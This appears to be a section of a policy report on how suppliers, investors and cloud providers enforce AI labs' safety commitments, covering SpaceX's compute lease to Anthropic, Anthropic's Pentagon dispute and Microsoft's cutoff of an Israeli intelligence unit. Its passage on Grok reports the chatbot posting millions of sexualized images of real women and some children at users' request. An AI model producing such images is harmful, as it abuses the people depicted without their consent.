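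After March 2027 the clause would save SpaceX at most 90 days. That would matter in a fast-moving emergency but hardly at all in a dispute over whether Anthropic was testing its models properly. SpaceX would usually do better to give notice without stating a reason, because it would then have nothing to prove. It told the SEC that either side could leave the agreement this way "without adverse contractual consequences."

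SpaceX also runs the buildings that house the computers, so it could switch them off even if the contract forbade it. Microsoft was similarly able to test GPT-4 in India because it already had the model. Anthropic could sue over an unlawful cutoff and would probably claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere, but a court might take months to decide, while Anthropic's customers would notice the cutoff within hours.

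### What SpaceX would lose by cutting Anthropic off

Under the earlier test, a supplier's threat is credible only if enforcing is worth more to it than the income it would give up. SpaceX would give up a large share of its revenue. One customer supplied 34.5 percent of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level.

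The $120.5 billion maximum still overstates what SpaceX would lose, since Anthropic can also leave in 2027 and SpaceX could rent the machines to someone else. SpaceX told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was scarce. The table shows what SpaceX would lose over one year in three hypothetical scenarios, assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed and paid $37.2 billion.

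| Market for computing power | What happens to the machines | New rent in the year | Loss to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tight | Idle for one month, then rented at twice the price | $68.2 billion | None; it gains $31.0 billion |
| Tight | Idle for one month, then rented at the same price | $34.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Slack | Idle for four months, then rented at half the price | $12.4 billion | $24.8 billion |

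In the earlier example, enforcement was worth $4 billion to the provider, not counting its shares in the lab. Of that, $3 billion came from lowering the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points and $1 billion from the benefit to its reputation. With those figures, SpaceX would carry out its threat in the tight market but not in the slack one. In the very tight market, it would want the computers back even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong.

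Five points is probably too high, because Anthropic could move a dangerous model to another supplier's machines. If the cutoff lowered the chance of disaster by only 1 point, enforcement would be worth $1.6 billion, which is too little for SpaceX to act even in the tight market.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya described something close to the very tight case in an exchange with Musk that was not about safety. In November 2026 he argued that SpaceX could cancel the lease during a shortage and sign a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected newly elected governors to slow the building of data centers. Musk replied that the contract also carried a risk for SpaceX, whose income would fall if computing power became cheap, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

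### What SpaceX might gain as a competitor

If SpaceX took the machines back, it could use them for Grok and win some of the customers that Anthropic could no longer serve. To replace the rent through sales alone, xAI would need another $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In May an analyst at New Street Research put Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year, Roytburg reported. Many of Anthropic's customers would go to OpenAI or Google rather than Grok.

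Colossus 1 may be of limited use to Grok anyway. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. The capacity Anthropic has since rented in the newer Colossus II would probably be more useful to Grok.

Musk seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that he told staff in November that earnings per chip mattered most, and that renting to Anthropic and Google was now more lucrative than building Grok. Taking back the computers would be an extremely expensive way to weaken a competitor, though a rival might accept the loss. The calculation would change if Grok improved enough to earn more per chip than Anthropic pays.

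The threat could also influence Anthropic even if SpaceX never carries it out. When Anthropic signed the lease, it was so short of computing capacity that it had been limiting its customers' use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had been growing at an annual rate of 80 times, when the company had planned for 10 (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). A company that short of capacity might avoid annoying SpaceX over matters unrelated to safety.

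### What an enforceable clause would need

Musk's condition is too vague for either company to rely on. "Actions that harm humanity" might include a crime someone commits with Claude's help, a military use, or job losses. Hajdari noted in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that Musk had given no threshold. A better definition would list events an outsider can check. For example, SpaceX could act if Anthropic's own tests rated a model as dangerous and Anthropic released it without the safeguards its published policy required. Anthropic can rewrite that policy, so the contract would have to specify which version applied. A list would miss dangers nobody had foreseen, so the companies might add a general category for severe harm, with a higher standard of proof.

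They would also need someone else to decide whether the event had happened, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Anthropic would be judging itself. An arbitrator or a technical panel, chosen before any dispute, could decide. Either would need Anthropic's test results and records of how people had used the model, which Anthropic could not safely show to a rival. An outside evaluator could examine them in confidence and tell SpaceX only whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

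SpaceX's contract with Google is a useful model for giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 chips by September 30, 2026. If it missed the date, it had a month's grace, after which Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. A harm clause could follow the same steps. SpaceX would send Anthropic a written notice with its evidence, and Anthropic might have two weeks to withdraw the model or add the missing safeguard. If Anthropic did neither, it would lose part of its capacity, and eventually all of it. Two weeks is too long when an attack is already under way, so the panel would also need the power to order the model's immediate suspension.

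A partial penalty is also more credible, because withholding a tenth of the capacity would cost SpaceX at most about $310 million a month, compared with $3.1 billion for withholding all of it. The penalty would not stop Anthropic from running the model elsewhere, so the order to suspend the model would have to apply wherever it ran.

An appeal would be little use if SpaceX had already given the machines to another customer. The contract could require SpaceX to keep them available for a few weeks while a second panel reviewed the decision, and to pay damages if the cutoff was wrong. It could also bar SpaceX from using reclaimed machines for Grok for a year. This would remove much of the competitive motive for reclaiming them, at a modest cost, since SpaceX could still rent them out.

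These protections would do little for Anthropic while SpaceX could still end the contracts on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. If a panel ruled against SpaceX, it could use that exit instead. Anthropic would need SpaceX to give up the exit or accept a much longer notice period. SpaceX would have good reasons to refuse, since it negotiated the exit for flexibility and relied on it when it told the SEC that its business was not substantially dependent on these contracts.

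### A responsible supplier or a rival with a threat

Musk's statement can be read as a supplier taking some responsibility for what its customer does. He questioned Anthropic's staff before agreeing to the lease and said publicly what would make him end it. He has also long worried about AI. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Musk had once been among the loudest voices calling AI a threat to humanity's existence. Anthropic's other large suppliers have made no comparable condition public.

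The less generous reading is that SpaceX gave itself an excuse to cut off a competitor whenever it liked. Musk's opinion of Anthropic has kept changing. Three months before the lease, he had called it "evil." In July, after a user on X suggested that he could kill Anthropic, he called it the leader in AI and said he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly," the Star-Telegram reported. By November he was mocking its fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision." SpaceX was also an awkward judge of harm because regulators in several countries were investigating xAI over sexualized images made by Grok.

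Since May, SpaceX seems to have acted more like a landlord than a safety enforcer or a saboteur. The US government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models were an obvious occasion to raise the condition, but there is no public sign that SpaceX did so, and by October it had agreed to supply far more computing power. Those new agreements gave Musk a chance to write and announce a real safety condition if he wanted one. He may have written one without announcing it, but his public comments have been about prices and shortages.

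The companies may end the deal for commercial reasons before SpaceX acts on its threat. In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that the contracts would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the computers back but that he expected the opposite, according to 东方财富网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026). Anthropic has arranged for up to two gigawatts of AMD-based capacity, half of it due in the first half of 2027. If that half arrives on time, Anthropic will have another source of computing power at about the time SpaceX can first end the deal without giving a reason.

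## Anthropic's investors in the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept two other promises that looked far more expensive. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. The government responded by trying to push Anthropic out of federal agencies and the defense industry, which gave Anthropic's investors a strong financial reason to ask it to give way.

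### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but never for the two forbidden uses. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor the terms.

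In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

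On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation is a government finding that a supplier is a security risk, and it restricts the supplier's use in defense contracts. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic had some bargaining power because the military used no other AI model for its most sensitive work. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

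Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so the ban, read literally, would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

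The formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

### A small contract and a large risk

The $200 million contract, spread over two years, was worth at most $100 million a year, or about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*.

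Investors were much more worried about other customers. Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and many of them also worked for the government or wanted to. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*). Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times what the contract could bring in over an average year.

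Anthropic was asking for emergency protection, so Rao had reason to emphasize the danger. But Lin accepted that more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were afraid or confused. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

An investor could therefore not mind losing the Pentagon's business and still badly want to stop the designation. The threat also came at a bad time, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, was arranging for employees to sell shares and was widely expected to go public.

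### What the backers did

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Anthropic was the biggest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Albergotti (2026) reported this on March 4 in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* and noted that other investors had also kept quiet. One said that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

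The last explanation makes Jassy's silence harder to interpret. He may have been protecting Amazon's own defense business, or he may have been doing what Anthropic wanted. No one has reported that he went beyond silence and encouraged the government to punish Anthropic.

The same day, Reuters reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Jassy and other major investors and partners. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had been in touch with Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors were also approaching their contacts in the administration.

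The most visible support came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, both Anthropic investors. It wrote to Hegseth on March 4 that it was "concerned" by reports that he might impose such a designation over "a procurement dispute." The letter did not name Anthropic or defend its restrictions. The group's members, which also include Apple and OpenAI, had a common interest that had little to do with Claude, since any of them might one day disagree with the Pentagon about a contract.

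Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but was disappointed that the dispute had become public, and thought Anthropic had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the publicity to win Anthropic more than it lost, and said Amodei had done the right thing either way. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay in support.

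These investors probably had little influence. Anthropic had more than 270 shareholders, and Mathews expected the largest to have the most influence. Still, these investors' comments show that shareholders disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Some had invested because of its reputation for caution, and giving up the restrictions would have damaged that reputation.

### Asking for calm and asking for concessions

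Nearly all the evidence is of investors asking Anthropic to keep the restrictions and argue more politely, rather than to give the restrictions up. Reuters spoke to seven people with knowledge of the investors' talks with Anthropic, which focused on avoiding a ban that would apply to all Pentagon contractors. Investors repeated their support for the company but said they wanted a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

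Some investors also thought it was too late for Amodei to back down. They said that appearing to capitulate would alienate employees and the many consumers who had recently started using Claude because of his stand. The risk of upsetting staff gave investors a reason not to press for a reversal, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 the staff's threat to leave had helped investors get the board's decision reversed.

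No one has reported that a major investor asked Anthropic to drop either restriction. A private request could have gone unreported, and people who brief journalists tend to describe their own side as reasonable.

The two kinds of pressure also overlap, because a settlement usually requires concessions. Late in the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data," according to *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, The Decoder's report on a leaked memo from Amodei to his staff. Amodei wrote that the phrase exactly matched the surveillance that most worried Anthropic, and the company refused. An investor who simply urged him to "find a solution" would in effect have been urging him toward deals like that one.

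### Amazon, Google and Microsoft as sellers of Claude

Google, AWS, and Microsoft also sell access to Claude. All three kept offering it to their customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

| Company | Where it kept selling Claude | What it did in court |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and GovCloud, its cloud for government work | Apparently nothing in its own name; a trade group it belongs to supported Anthropic |
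| Google | Vertex AI, its equivalent of Bedrock | Apparently nothing in its own name; some employees supported Anthropic as individuals |
| Microsoft | Its office software, the programming site GitHub and its AI Foundry service | Filed its own brief supporting Anthropic's request for a pause |

The three companies adopted a narrow reading of the ban within about a week of Hegseth's post. That reading protected most of Anthropic's sales through their clouds, and it mattered more than anything the companies said. If their lawyers had taken the post literally, the companies could have stopped selling Claude and perhaps stopped supplying Anthropic with computers. The narrow reading also suited the companies, because they earned money both from selling Claude and from supplying Anthropic.

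None of these investors offered to keep selling Claude for Pentagon work while the ban stood. Amazon told defense customers it would help them move to "alternatives running on AWS," its cloud business, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Amazon could therefore keep those customers even as Anthropic lost them.

Of Anthropic's investors, Microsoft took the strongest public action. On March 10 it asked Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) explained that it sold the military products containing Anthropic's technology and would have to start rebuilding them at once, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude. It also warned that companies would have to plan for the possibility of any contract dispute ending in a designation.

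Microsoft also told the court that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control." The first limit matches Anthropic's restriction, but the second is much weaker than Anthropic's because it would allow a drone to choose and kill its own targets in a war that people had started. Microsoft also praised the Pentagon's aims and called for a negotiated settlement. Even so, a large investor and military supplier endorsed part of a lab's safety commitment while the government was punishing the lab for it.

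*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic. Four trade groups, including the Information Technology Industry Council, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both of its cases. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists several investment groups, such as Omidyar Network and Candide Group, among Anthropic's supporters in the appeals court.

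Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft sent a letter asking the companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The letter also covered contracts signed by "the frontier labs they invest in," so the groups were asking the investors to enforce a safety commitment.

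### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued on March 9 in California, where Lin heard the case, and in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had not given the company a fair chance to respond before it acted. She also held that nothing in the law let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

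The evidence included a March 4 email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, told him that "we are very close here" on a contract. Two days earlier, Michael had written a memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat.

The appeals court considered a broader law passed in 2018. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war. On September 25 it upheld the decision two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude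 Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" implied deception, and that Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth announced remains blocked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

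The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the Pentagon. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records until the dispute became public, and she concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. If she is right, Anthropic might have lost only a small contract by refusing more quietly, and the investors who blamed Amodei's manner had a point, even though the government had no right to punish him for it. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, in which case a more diplomatic refusal would not have helped.

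### What the investors changed

Anthropic kept both restrictions, and investors seem to have influenced its tone at most. On March 3, the same week he held talks with Anthropic's investors, Amodei told an audience of investors that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common than we have differences." AllMind's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reports that he also apologized publicly for the leaked memo, in which he had attacked OpenAI and accused the administration of punishing Anthropic for not praising or donating to Trump.

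Investors may not deserve credit even for that. The designation gave Amodei his own reasons to be conciliatory, and Lin described Amodei's private emails to the Pentagon as respectful from December onward. Amodei had also been exchanging draft contract language with Michael for three months before reporters learned of the investors' efforts. When the March talks failed, Anthropic sued, which was unlikely to ease tensions. But the lawsuit did offer investors what they most wanted, a way to stop the wider ban without giving up the restrictions.

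Investors kept backing Anthropic throughout the dispute. Google and Amazon both agreed to buy more shares that spring, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and late May. The company had refused a powerful customer and faced losses that its finance chief put in the billions, but it still had no trouble raising money. This kind of case would weaken Hermle and Leicht's prediction that funders will not tolerate costly safety promises.

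But the refusal hurt Anthropic's business far less than investors had feared. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days, and Lin's March order blocked the wider ban after four weeks. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, nearly as much as it had been on course in early March to earn in a whole year. The promise looked very expensive for about a month, and investors tolerated it. They might have been less patient if large customers had kept leaving through the summer.

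No major backer enforced the promise either. None is known to have threatened to withdraw its money or computers if Anthropic gave in. Amodei and his colleagues held to the restrictions for their own reasons, helped by knowing that many employees and customers agreed with them.

Amazon and Google held nonvoting shares, but this probably made little difference. No one has reported that either wanted to overrule Amodei on the restrictions, and even a shareholder with votes would have struggled to replace directors in the three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and his deadline. Amazon could have applied pressure faster by threatening to cut off the data centers Anthropic depended on, but there is no sign that it did.

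Jassy also had access to the government, which does not require voting shares. He reportedly declined to use that access on Anthropic's behalf in March, but in June he used it to raise security concerns about Anthropic's models.

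## When cloud providers limit a customer: Grok and an Israeli military unit

The restrictions that the Pentagon rejected were part of Anthropic's terms of use, and Anthropic's suppliers have similar rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, forbids customers to use its AI services "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control" (AWS, 2025). The ban also covers other companies' models that Amazon sells, such as Claude. Amazon's standard terms therefore already contained a version of one of the two disputed restrictions when its chief executive declined to take Anthropic's side in March 2026. A military customer may have negotiated different terms, however.

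A cloud provider can enforce its terms without owning shares or holding board seats, because every customer has agreed to them. In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms by cutting off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. That winter, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted huge numbers of sexualized images of women. Microsoft's and Amazon's rules forbid such images, but Elon Musk's companies had their own data centers.

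### What the terms forbid

Microsoft applies an Acceptable Use Policy to its online services, from file storage to chatbots. Customers may not use them to break the law, "to violate the rights of others," to hack or to mine cryptocurrency, among other things. Customers of its AI services must also follow a code of conduct. In the 2025 version, Microsoft bans unlawful surveillance, hate speech and content that promotes "non-consensual intimate activity whether or not it is sexually explicit." It also tells customers to test their applications continuously and to put strong technical controls on their inputs and outputs.

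Amazon's general policy (AWS, 2021) is shorter. It bans illegal activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence and a few other abuses. Amazon's AI policy also bans non-consensual sexual imagery, unlawful tracking of people and deliberate attempts to get around safety filters.

These rules mostly concern what people do with a service, whereas frontier safety policies mostly concern what a lab does before anyone uses its model. Suppose a lab rented chips from Microsoft, trained a model that could help make biological weapons and released it without the tests it had promised. The lab would not obviously have broken the Acceptable Use Policy until someone used the model to do harm.

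The ban on illegal use may offer a way around this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a lab that ignored its framework might breach its cloud contract as well as the law. The provider would still have to show that training or releasing the model counted as an illegal use of its service.

### What a provider can see

AWS (2026) promises in its customer agreement not to access a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law. It still knows who is paying, how much storage and computing power they use, and in which region. AWS could tell from this that a lab had started using thousands more chips, but not whether the lab had tested the resulting model.

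AI services are easier to monitor than rented machines. When a business sends questions to a model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft may run automated classifiers, programs that look for forbidden requests and answers. It can approve some customers for modified filtering or monitoring. A small company that builds a customer-service chatbot this way may therefore be more visible to its provider than a frontier lab that runs its own software on rented machines.

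Providers can also ask customers for information about how they use a service. Amazon's AI policy requires customers to disclose their intended uses and their compliance on request, so Amazon could in principle ask a lab how it tested a model. But this requirement covers only Amazon's AI services, and a lab that just rents chips might argue that it doesn't apply.

### From a question to a cutoff

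The standard terms give both companies a range of responses.

| Response | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Looking into a suspected breach | May scan use of its AI services automatically | May investigate, and may ask AI customers to explain their uses |
| Limiting part of the service | May restrict an AI service if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" the customer broke the rules | May remove or disable access to particular content |
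| Suspension | Gives reasonable notice unless it thinks it must act at once, and suspends only as much as necessary | May suspend immediately on notice, for reasons including a serious breach or a security risk |
| Ending the service | May withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it decides that an AI customer broke the rules | May end the agreement if the customer does not fix a serious breach within 30 days, or for any reason on 30 days' notice |

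Amazon takes little financial risk when it suspends an ordinary customer. It can still charge any fees the customer incurs during the suspension. It accepts no liability for the customer's lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous twelve months, so a small business suspended by mistake would recover little.

Large labs negotiate their own contracts. A company that has promised Amazon $110 billion through 2036 would be unlikely to let Amazon end the contract on 30 days' notice. Anthropic did not publish its main cloud contracts with its prospectus, so outsiders can't tell how much of this standard power Amazon still has over it.

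### Grok's nine days

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

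The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, estimated a higher number. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of an estimated total of 4.6 million images is about three million. If the sample was random, the sampling error was probably less than one percentage point, so the two estimates differ mainly because of what they counted. The center included men and children, while the Times counted only women and did so cautiously. About 23,000 of the center's three million images depicted children, according to The Verge Today's *In nine days, Grok shared 1.8 million sexualized images of women* (2026).

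A cloud provider could easily have proved that images like these broke its rules, because Grok posted them publicly. But the rules cover only what customers do with the provider's own services. If a cloud company that offers Grok removes it from its catalog, that company's customers lose access. People using Grok on X would be unaffected as long as xAI could run the chatbot on other machines. Musk's companies had plenty, including the Memphis data center that SpaceX later leased to Anthropic, and no outside cloud company could have cut off Grok's access to them.

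X itself reduced the number of images by limiting the feature to paying subscribers on January 8, amid what the Times called a "global outcry from victims and regulators." The images tailed off but did not stop, The Verge Today reported. Charging for access meant fewer people could misuse the feature, and X would have payment details for those who did. But subscribers could apparently still make the images. Microsoft's code would have required controls on the requests and the results. By May, regulators in several countries were investigating xAI over the images.

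### The archive in the Netherlands

Microsoft had far more power over its Israeli military customer, which kept its data in Microsoft's buildings, but knew much less about what the customer was doing. In 2021 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft and the unit then worked on moving large volumes of intelligence material into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

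Unit 8200 used Azure to build a system for collecting, replaying and analyzing the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. A Dutch data center held as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried The Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store.

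Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defense ministry after employees and members of the public raised concerns. Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

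On August 6 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, revealed the phone-call archive. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the article contained "additional and precise allegations." On September 25 Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

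Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but neither its current Acceptable Use Policy nor the 2025 code of conduct uses that phrase. The code bans "unlawful" surveillance, but a government could argue that a program its own laws permit is lawful. The code also bans ongoing surveillance of people without their consent, lawful or not, but only when the customer uses Microsoft's AI services. When the customer only stores data, the closest rule is the ban on violating the rights of others. Microsoft therefore had to interpret broad wording, and a company less willing to act could have interpreted the same words differently.

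### Evidence without reading the data

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. The Guardian and its partners had reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*.

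An investigator could use records like these to work out which unit held an account, how much it was storing and where, and whether it was also using AI to translate. But the bills could not show what was in the archive, and a hospital system or a mapping agency might also need an enormous archive and translation software. The Guardian's sources described the archive's contents. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

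Microsoft then gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Putting the burden of proof on the customer is a practical way to enforce a rule without reading private data, because the customer has the evidence. A cloud provider could treat a lab the same way, by cutting part of its capacity unless it produces its safety tests.

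The Decoder pointed out that because nobody examined the data, the investigation did not establish what the unit had stored or how it had used it. Microsoft has confirmed only "elements" of The Guardian's reporting.

Some of the missing information may have been inside Microsoft. The company investigated a claim that its Israeli office had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The office's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several of its governance managers have also left. In its June summary, Microsoft does not mention the departures but promises to review how it handles security clearances in some countries outside the US. An employee with a clearance might know what a military customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters. That could help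 explain why the first review found nothing, although Microsoft has not said so.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article and about six weeks before Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken the company's terms. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so it is unconfirmed whether the data reached AWS.

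The article therefore did more than the cutoff to get the recordings removed from Azure. The cutoff stopped the unit from moving them back to the same accounts and from using the disabled AI services, but there is little reason to think it ended the surveillance.

Amazon's AI policy also bans "unlawful" tracking and monitoring of people, and its general policy forbids violating their rights. But Amazon may be less free to enforce those rules in Israel. In 2021 it and Google won the contract for Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud program. Globes reported that their agreements are believed to let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's do and to make it hard for either company to cancel on its own. If so, the unit could move from a supplier that could cut it off to one that had agreed in advance to limit its power to do so. A lab worried about its provider's safety rules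 could negotiate the same protection.

Microsoft seems to have lost business. By May 2026, defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates cited by Globes. The ministry was due to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, reportedly on a smaller scale. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the company's image in Israel as at a low. The cutoff can't explain all of the lost business, because Nimbus had been drawing public bodies toward Amazon and Google since 2021.

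### Why Microsoft acted against this customer

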